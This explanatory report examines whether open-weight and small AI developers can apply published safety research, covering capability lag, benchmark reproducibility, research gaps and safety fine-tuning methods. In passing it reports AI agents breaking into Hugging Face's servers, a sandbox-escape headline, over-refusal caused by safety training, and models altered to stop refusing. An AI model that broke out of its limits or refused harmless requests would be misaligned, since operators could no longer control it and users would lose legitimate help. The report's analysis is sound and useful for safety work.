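# Can open-source and small-group AI developers use published safety research?

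## Who builds AI outside the large closed companies, and what safety research can they read?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Companies, universities, government institutes and independent researchers publish a great deal of it, and much of it is free to read. The best-known AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ people to write and apply this research. These companies keep their strongest models closed, which means customers can send text to the company's servers and get text back but cannot download the model itself.

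Many people build AI outside the large closed companies. Some work at companies worth tens of billions of dollars, and some work alone at home on a gaming computer. Whether published safety research can help depends a good deal on the developer.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. A large model has billions or trillions of weights.

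Pretraining gives the weights most of their content. The developer has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in a text, and after every batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to make them more accurate. Over trillions of words the model learns grammar, facts and skills, including some the developer may not want it to have. Most small groups cannot afford this stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its model Kimi K2.5. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 180 years to do the same.

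Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to make it stop declining those requests.

An open-weight release makes a model's weights public, so anyone can download, run and change them. An open-source release adds the training code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. Özcan and colleagues complain, fairly, that companies often call a release "open" while holding back the data or the code. The difference matters for safety because someone with only the finished weights can fine-tune the model or put filters around it, but cannot remove hazardous material from the pretraining data. The original developer cannot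 recall the weights after release. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Five kinds of developer

Outside the closed companies, the developers with the most money are open-weight companies such as Moonshot AI. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company was on track for a funding round at a valuation of $50 billion. Its Chinese rivals Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish weights, as do the American firms Amazon and Nvidia. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes how some companies use open models to support their other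 businesses: IBM sells consulting and software around its models, Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to draw customers into their clouds. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek find it harder to make money from open models, though a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion helps.

Non-profit and university laboratories have far less money and tend to disclose more. In September 2025, a Swiss consortium released the language model Apertus with its weights, code and data, which very few developers of large language models have done since ChatGPT appeared. A laboratory like this runs its own pretraining, so it can try safety methods that developers who start from finished weights cannot. Outsiders can also check what it did, because the code and data are public.

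Small start-ups and volunteer groups rarely pretrain large models. Nous Research, which grew out of an online collective of volunteers, became known for fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models and publishing the results under the name Hermes. A group this small may have nobody whose job is safety.

Downstream developers modify or deploy a model that someone else trained. Nous Research does this too, so the categories overlap, but most downstream developers are not AI laboratories. Some use a model in their own business, and others are hosting firms, which run open-weight models for customers on their own servers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper that argues for more American open releases, names Together AI and Fireworks as hosting firms. It also notes that developers who want a model to modify increasingly start with Alibaba's Qwen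 or with DeepSeek. Downstream developers are hard to count. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Only a small fraction of that number of organisations could pay for pretraining.

Uncontrolled developers are people whom no regulator, customer or platform can in practice hold to safety rules. They have no head office, but they may leave traces online. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose weights somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. One person can upload dozens of models, so this figure doesn't measure how many people make them, and many uploaders presumably just want a chatbot that does not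 lecture them. Hugging Face could remove the listings but not the copies on private machines. An anonymous person who alters one of those copies at home is the clearest current example of an uncontrolled developer.

### The forms in which safety research arrives

Safety research is published in papers and in several other forms. Papers often take the most work for readers to use.

| Form | What the developer gets | What the developer still has to do |
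|---|---|---|
| Ideas and warnings | An argument or experiment about how a model could go wrong, for instance by hiding its aims from its trainers | Judge whether the danger applies, and devise a response |
| Training methods | A recipe for changing what a model learns, for instance by training it on people's rankings of its answers | Write or adapt code, find data, pay for computing |
| Datasets | Files of examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals | Check the quality and the licence, then train or test on them |
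| Evaluation code | Programs that set a model tasks and score the results, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute | Install it, run it, and decide which score is good enough |
| Guard classifiers | A separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not, such as Meta's Llama Guard | Connect it to the system and pay to run it on the traffic |
| Interpretability tools | Software for examining what happens inside a model while it works, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope | Learn to read the output, and often rebuild the tool for a different model |
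| Company safety policies | A document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and how it will respond, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Work out which of the commitments a smaller organisation could keep |

Guard classifiers and evaluation code come closest to being ready-made, because a developer can use either without retraining anything. An interpretability tool built for one particular model is less ready for a developer with another model, who gets only a method and some example code.

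This list includes company safety policies, although no company writes one for outsiders to run, because they show a small developer what a large one considers worth testing. Some are more useful to copy than others. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed them in 2025, the French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' input but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta did have a framework, but released its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment against it. A start-up that looked to the nearest open-weight company for guidance could have found very little.

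### From publication to a safer system

Published safety research makes a system safer only if a developer finds it, understands it, gets it to run, pays for it and wants to use it. It must also work on that developer's own model, and the protection must remain in place after release.

If, for illustration, four in five of the developers who reach each step get past it, about one in five remains after seven steps (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). If someone made one step effortless, say by supplying code that runs at the first attempt for everybody, the share would rise to about 26 per cent. That gain is worth having, but most developers would still not complete all the steps, which is why we can infer little about the safety of the resulting systems from free access to papers.

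The steps differ in how hard they are and why. Finding and understanding the research takes time and training that a volunteer may lack. Getting it to run depends on whether the researchers released usable code, and they often do not. Developers also need money for computing time and staff.

Developers who can afford to add safeguards may still not want them, and their reluctance is not always a sign of bad intent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models in its investigation. According to CBS News, the models' guardrails misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. @IT identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM. Hugging Face had a legitimate and urgent reason to prefer a model with weaker safeguards.

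A published safety method may not work on a developer's own model, which is easy to overlook. Researchers test a method on particular models, and the models that people download vary enormously in size. Among the ten most popular text generators on Hugging Face in 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. A training recipe that works at one end of that range may do nothing useful at the other, and the developer won't know without testing it.

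The last step, staying in place after release, is specific to open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, which developers give up when they publish the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests remains in the published weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily. This step matters much less for a hosting firm such as Together AI, which keeps the model on its own servers and can still filter its customers' traffic whatever other people do with their copies.

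So different developers tend to get stuck at different steps of the sequence. Moonshot AI can probably afford anything in the table above, but it may not want to use it, and the protection may not last after the model is released. A university laboratory may badly want to use a method but not have enough computing power. Someone who strips out refusals on purpose does not want the protection, and better documentation will not change that.

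### How far behind are the models in these developers' hands?

When a safeguard fails on a weak model, the damage is limited. How much damage a failure can do on an open-weight model therefore depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the overall lag of open-weight models had averaged four months since January. It based this on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, was around three months, so open-weight developers were keeping pace but not obviously catching up.

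Other measurements give similar results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched them. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models directly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

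The true gap may be wider. Raschka notes that closed companies may reach a given level in private well before they release anything. Developers can also train towards public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the gap would be closer to eight months than four. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect, and that private tests may make open models look worse than they are because testers often run the models through third-party hosts.

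Cyber capability deserves its own figure because it can quickly lead to harm. AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

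A later estimate is at the upper end of that range. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the later estimate is poor evidence that the gap has widened again.

Measuring the gap in months can also make it look smaller than it is, at least for cyberattacks, because frontier models now improve a lot in a few months. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights were released. Yet Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2 per cent overall in government tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

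Hobbyists are a little further behind the frontier than Moonshot AI, because Kimi K3 is too big to run on a home computer. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to an August 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Somala and Emberson.

AISI describes these months of lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The abilities are also cheap to use. One run of AISI's network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

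With GLM-5.3, some of that time has already run out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged the model strong at building complete cyber exploits on its own, five months after their employer, Anthropic, had announced that ability in a closed model. They also judged GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so its judgment of the safeguards calls for some caution, but Epoch AI also reported evidence of the capability. In October 2026 it found that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

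## How much published safety research can an outsider run?

Anyone who releases or hosts a model like GLM-5.3 has good reason to look for safeguards in published research. Much of what they find will not run as supplied, and on some subjects they will find very little.

### Getting the code to run

Benchmarks are the published safety research that outsiders are most likely to be able to run, because their makers intend other people to use them. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. A safety benchmark might give a model several hundred harmful requests and count the refusals.

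In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to find and run every safety benchmark on three topics: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards), prompt injection (instructions planted in a document or web page that hijack a model reading it) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). They found 31 benchmark papers from between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024. As a control group, they took 382 other papers on the same topics from four curated reading lists.

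An accessible online repository of code and data accompanied 87 per cent of the benchmark papers but only 44 per cent of the control papers. Without one, a developer would have to rebuild the method from the paper's description, and a small group may have nobody who can do that. The reading lists favour well-known work, so the figure for safety papers in general could be even lower.

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, then separately followed the instructions in each benchmark repository on a server with four A100 data-centre graphics chips. They gave up on code that would not run after four hours of setup and debugging. Where their results differed, Chu and colleagues kept the better one. The testing took more than 220 person-hours.

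Even on these generous terms, only 39 per cent of the 31 papers had benchmarks that ran without changes. Repairs raised the share to 68 per cent. The testers could not run the code from another 10 per cent, and the rest offered only data or had no public repository. Just 16 per cent had an installation guide without flaws. Four papers had no public code, and among the 27 with a repository, roughly 44 per cent had benchmarks that ran as supplied.

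Most of the faults were mundane, such as instructions that listed the wrong version of a software library, or code with a file path that existed only on its author's computer. OpenAI's Python library caused a good deal of trouble because 21 of the 27 repositories relied on it and OpenAI had changed how programs call it. Six of the 21 had not handled the change properly. When the two testers hit this problem, one rewrote the calls for the new version and the other patched the library.

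Both repairs worked, but each left the tester running a slightly different benchmark from the one in the paper. Chu and colleagues worry that scores from differently repaired copies may not be comparable. For a small developer comparing its model's safety with another's, this would be worse than a crash, because no error message would reveal the problem. Coding assistants can probably do much of the repair work now, which should save hours, but they won't make different groups' repairs match.

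A volunteer would probably also take longer than the testers, who needed about two hours on average to get a benchmark running and complete it. The testers had expertise in the field and hardware that few hobbyists own. The repositories did not become significantly easier to run over the two years. Chu and colleagues blame the incentives, because paper reviewers don't assess code and the early-career researchers who struggle with it have little power to change this.

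Working code may earn a benchmark more citations, but the evidence is limited. Benchmarks that ran as supplied attracted significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code, while those that needed repairs had no significant advantage over those with none. However, Chu and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared working code directly with code that needed repairs, and citations also rose steeply with the fame of a paper's best-known author. Citations are also a poor measure of adoption by small developers, because someone who runs a benchmark before uploading a model to Hugging Face does not usually write a paper about it.

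The results are also getting old and cover only three topics. Evaluation kits that package many benchmarks in a common format may have since fixed some of the problems. Still, well under half of benchmark authors supplied working code, even though they had more reason to do so than most researchers.

### Which subjects the research covers

A developer also has to find research on the right subject. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 on AI safety. The yearly number rose from 34 to 1,282. The table gives the seven largest subjects and some of the smallest.

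| Subject | Papers | What the research is about |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | Working out what happens inside a model |
| Red-teaming | 422 | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
| Alignment training | 398 | Training a model to behave as its developer intends |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | Making a model withstand inputs designed to mislead it |
| Safeguards | 124 | Defences such as filters on prompts and answers |
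| Scalable oversight | 113 | Supervising models on work that people struggle to judge |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | Measuring harmful, biased or unreliable output |
| Monitoring | 18 | Watching a running model for signs of trouble |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | Whether models hide their aims |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | Testing whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack |
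| Control | 2 | Limiting the damage from a model that works against its developer |
| Biorisk | 1 | Misuse of models in biology |

A small group that wants its chatbot to refuse harmful requests, or wants to know how easily users can persuade it to comply, has hundreds of papers to choose from. Work of this kind, which attacks, tests or constrains models, rose from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025, while attempts to understand models fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Silva and Oduro connect this shift with the spread of chat models.

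The same group would find almost nothing in these proceedings on whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. This is a particular problem for open-weight developers, because they cannot withdraw a released model if they later learn that it could.

The count understates the amount of work on dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshop papers, industry reports and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The count also excludes government evaluations such as AISI's cyber tests, where much of this work appears. Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, too. Their safety category included only 27 per cent of the papers that other researchers had earlier classified as safety. The rough proportions between large and small subjects are more reliable than the total, but even these would shift if the count included company reports.

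Silva and Oduro mainly argue that safety researchers neglect racial harm, especially harm to Black communities. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro classify most research on discrimination as AI ethics, where they counted 4,226 papers, so a start-up whose model ranks job applicants would do better to search the ethics literature.

Published safety research gives small developers little evidence of how a safeguard performs once real customers use it. Nearly 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated scores, and only 0.8 per cent, or fewer than twenty papers in six years, draw on deployed systems. A hosting firm can therefore learn a lot about how a filter scored on a benchmark but very little about how many paying customers it frustrated.

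### What companies keep back

The large companies run deployed systems all day, so they presumably know much more about this than they publish. They share some of what they know only with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information in confidence. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

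The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, shows some of what outsiders are missing. Members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could serve a harmless or dangerous purpose. It hoped to say more about these later in the year, but called some of the tools it wanted to share "too sensitive to release publicly". Evaluations of biological hazards are therefore scarce in the conference literature, and some of the existing work is confidential.

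Frontier Model Forum members can publish model weights, as Meta and Google do, but Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies first, and a volunteer group is unlikely to be next. Members may also brief governments, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and sometimes informal, so there may be no record for a small developer to read.

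Outsiders have more trouble establishing what else the companies hold back, because companies have little reason to publish a list. The examples a company uses to train its own classifiers are probably on it. A large file of dangerous prompts, labelled by whether the filter should catch them, would help a small developer train a filter, but it would also help an attacker get past one. Details of the infrastructure that screens customers' traffic raise the same problem. Outsiders can reasonably suspect that companies guard both, but there is much less evidence for this than for the Forum's datasets.

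Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give several reasons why companies might not publish safety research. A paper may help attackers understand a defence. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them would help commercial rivals or foreign governments. Writing papers also takes effort. They add that companies risk little by publishing interpretability research and more by publishing some work on defences against attack. If companies act on that difference, outsiders will have plenty of published research to help them understand models, but less to help them protect models.

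The available counts do not show that companies now publish less safety research than they used to. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or between two and three a month. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, nine covered safety evaluations, and none covered control. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, and includes 255 company papers on safety and reliability. Company research on alignment and on testing sped up noticeably over that period, while work on risks after deployment stayed a low priority.

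The evidence for later in 2025 is weaker. Finke (2026), in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, had a language model sort the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from the same three companies. Safety's share of the output was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the sample had missed a separate Anthropic site full of alignment research, which could account for much of the fall. A share can also fall while the number of safety papers grows, if the company's publications about its products grow faster.

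These counts can't show how much work the companies did but never published. *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes with confidence, based on several accounts, that leading companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less certain why. Finke relays reports from safety researchers at Google DeepMind who find it hard to get permission to publish. These accounts are second-hand, though they fit the reasons that Delaney and colleagues list. Even if a company published more every year, outsiders couldn't tell whether its unpublished work was growing faster.

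### Research done on open-weight models

It helps small groups that other researchers outside the large companies also lack access to closed models, and so do much of their work on models that anyone can download.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3. It reviews about 550 papers that mentioned one of them in the title or abstract. In 258 of these papers (242 without duplicates), researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. Some 67 per cent of the 258 involved fine-tuning, 27 per cent examined a model's internal workings, 27 per cent compressed models to run on cheaper hardware, and 16 per cent made other modifications.

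Miller and colleagues collected 137 papers that used closed models. Except in eight fine-tuning papers, which they had deliberately searched for, researchers had done little with these models besides send them prompts. OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service, but customers could upload at most 512 megabytes of data and adjust only a few settings, and they could not see what the training changed inside the model.

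Two of the examples are safety experiments that nobody outside OpenAI could have run on GPT-4. Researchers in Singapore found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered for refusing harmful requests, and edited those layers to make the models resist jailbreaks. The edited models still answered harmless prompts well. Another group showed that a small edit to a single layer could make a model give harmful answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance.

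When a study uses an open model, a small group can download the same model and repeat the work exactly. Even a well-funded laboratory may be unable to repeat work on a closed model, because the company can retire the version the researchers used. Small groups can often get the necessary hardware too. Most of the models in the sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Miller and colleagues estimate that these run on one GPU or a small cluster, depending on how much the user compresses them.

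The CSET study covers research of every kind, including medical chatbots and Chinese vocabulary, so it does not measure how much safety research depends on open weights. Silva and Oduro's count gives a rough idea. Nearly 38 per cent of the safety papers, or about 820, analyse the inside of a model. Company employees can do that with their own closed models, but almost everyone else needs open weights. Research that only involves prompting often uses open models as well. For example, the stored results of JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, come from attacks on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and two closed ones from OpenAI, according to Chu and colleagues.

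Open weights do not help with every question. None of the eight model families came with its pretraining data, so researchers could not use them to trace a dangerous ability back to the text the model learned it from. They need open-source models for that. Miller and colleagues name OLMo and BLOOM, and Apertus would now work too.

The models in the CSET sample are also old and small by current standards, and none came out after April 2024. This matters less to a hobbyist than to Moonshot AI. A hobbyist's graphics card can only hold a model of about that size anyway, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2, and the company would have to repeat an experiment on its own model before relying on the result.

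## Which published training methods can a small team use, and at what cost?

For a few dollars' worth of computing, a small team can change how an open-weight model answers dangerous requests. The team can train the model on examples of safe answers, train it to favour safer answers over worse ones, or have it criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. These methods change how the model uses what it knows, but they do not reliably remove hazardous knowledge, which is the aim of filtering the pretraining data. Preparing and testing the methods usually takes more effort than running them.

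### Examples of safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. After enough examples of polite refusals to requests for burglary instructions and similar content, the model tends to refuse related requests that were not in the training data.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that safety training takes few pairs of instructions and safe responses. At the time, hobbyists and academics were teaching Meta's first LLaMA models to follow instructions without any deliberate safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues read one such model's responses to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. They then took 2,000 hostile questions from a public Anthropic dataset and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe responses. They mixed between 100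 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary training examples.

Training on just 100 safety examples began to reduce the model's harmfulness, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Its scores on ordinary tests barely fell. With all 2,000 examples, its score on a set of yes-or-no reading questions dropped from 77.2 to 77.1. The training ran on two workstation graphics cards.

Training on more safety examples had a side effect that researchers now call over-refusal. The model with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious in response to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") still complied fairly often when the same kind of request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests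 and expected skilled attackers to get past the training.

### Preferences between answers

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. Companies have long used such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes two rounds of training. They first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A poor reward model can therefore spoil the result.

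Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, trains directly on the comparisons by minimising this loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

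| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | The prompt |
| $y_w$, $y_l$ | The preferred ("winning") answer and the rejected ("losing") one |
| $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | The probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for its weights |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | The same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model |
| $\beta$ | A positive number that sets how strongly the training holds the model close to that copy |
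| $\sigma$ | A function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over all the comparisons in the dataset |

The reward model drops out through a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ did exist, and the trainer wanted as much of it as possible without straying too far from the starting model. The best achievable model would then be

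$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts one reward from the other. If the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma$ of that difference, what remains is the expression inside the loss.

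Before training, the model and its frozen copy give each answer the same probability, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss for a single comparison is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, then with β at 0.1 the value inside σ is about 0.46, σ is about 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49. With a higher β, a smaller change to the model would give the same loss.

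The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* may appeal to a small team because it works much like supervised fine-tuning, with one dataset and one training run. The team still has to find preference comparisons that cover the behaviour it cares about. The paper leaves open how well the resulting model handles prompts unlike those in its training data, such as many jailbreaks.

### Written principles

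Paying people to write or compare answers is expensive, so Anthropic tried handing much of this work to the model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which developers write a short list of principles, the "constitution". The model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a later phase, in which an AI system with the principles in its prompt replaces people in judging answers for reinforcement learning.

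Small models may not be good enough critics. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reproduced the method on Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The model's harmlessness score improved by 40 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell by 9 per cent. The training also caused signs of model collapse, a deterioration that can occur when a model learns from its own flawed output. The paper suggests having a stronger model check the revisions before they are used for training.

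*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model to help train a small one to take on a persona. The researchers wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements each for eleven personas, ranging from loving to malicious. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open-weight model, answered prompts while following a constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without one. The researchers then trained the small model with DPO (β = 0.1), using the larger model's answers as the preferred ones and the small model's as the rejected ones. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these.

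They did this with three models of between 4 and 8 billion parameters and published the code and training data. The personas were fairly durable. When a conversation opened with an answer from the original Llama model, a classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the new persona in the next answer, compared with 0.79 for models that had gone through only the DPO stage.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except with the malicious persona. But the Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona meant to tell hard truths, though its score on another test rose by more than ten points. The experiments also measured character rather than safety. In one example, all the personas declined to say where to buy steroids, differing only in tone. A team that mainly needs refusals therefore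 has less evidence for this method than for the simpler ones.

At least one developer outside the large companies has applied the general idea to a released model. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss team behind Apertus aligned it with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values.

### Safety data for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A small team that trains a model to do this can undo much of the model's earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured one case in which reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, warns of similar damage from later training in general.

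Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a dataset of just 1,000 examples to repair this. They gathered about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 public sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. For each prompt, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer based on a written policy for that type of request. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the results, and only 2,368 got full marks on three criteria. The researchers cut these to 1,000, balanced across topics and sources.

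Fine-tuning five reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the STAR-1 dataset raised their share of safe answers across four benchmarks by an average of 40 percentage points, while their reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 55.7 to 94.6 per cent safe. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 93.3 per cent with STAR-1, compared with 70.6 per cent with SafeChain, an earlier and larger dataset of 40,000 examples.

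Over-refusal also returned. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, and added up to 915 of them to the training data. The share of borderline but innocent requests that two models handled properly rose from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent, but the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent. A team has to decide how to balance the two, and a tutoring company would probably choose differently from a medical one.

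### The safety tax

A model's safety tax includes the ability it loses through safety training, as well as the developer's time and money. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the size of any fall in the model's reasoning score, from J(θ₀) before safety training to J(θ) afterwards.

Huang and colleagues found that safety training caused a far larger loss of ability than Wang and colleagues did. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples with a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent, but the average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 the model had scored before it was trained to reason. With 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which contain longer reasoning, the average score fell only to 56.3, but 30.8 per cent of answers remained harmful.

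Both groups also tested the same model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, so their results can be compared more closely. Each dataset in the table supplied 1,000 examples. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Safety data | Tested by | Unsafe answers, before and after | GPQA score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | Huang and colleagues | 50.7% → 6.3% | 55.6 → 40.4 |
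| SafeChain sample | Huang and colleagues | 50.7% → 42.1% | 55.6 → 54.6 |
| STAR-1 | Wang and colleagues | 31.6% → 3.9% | 56.6 → 61.6 |

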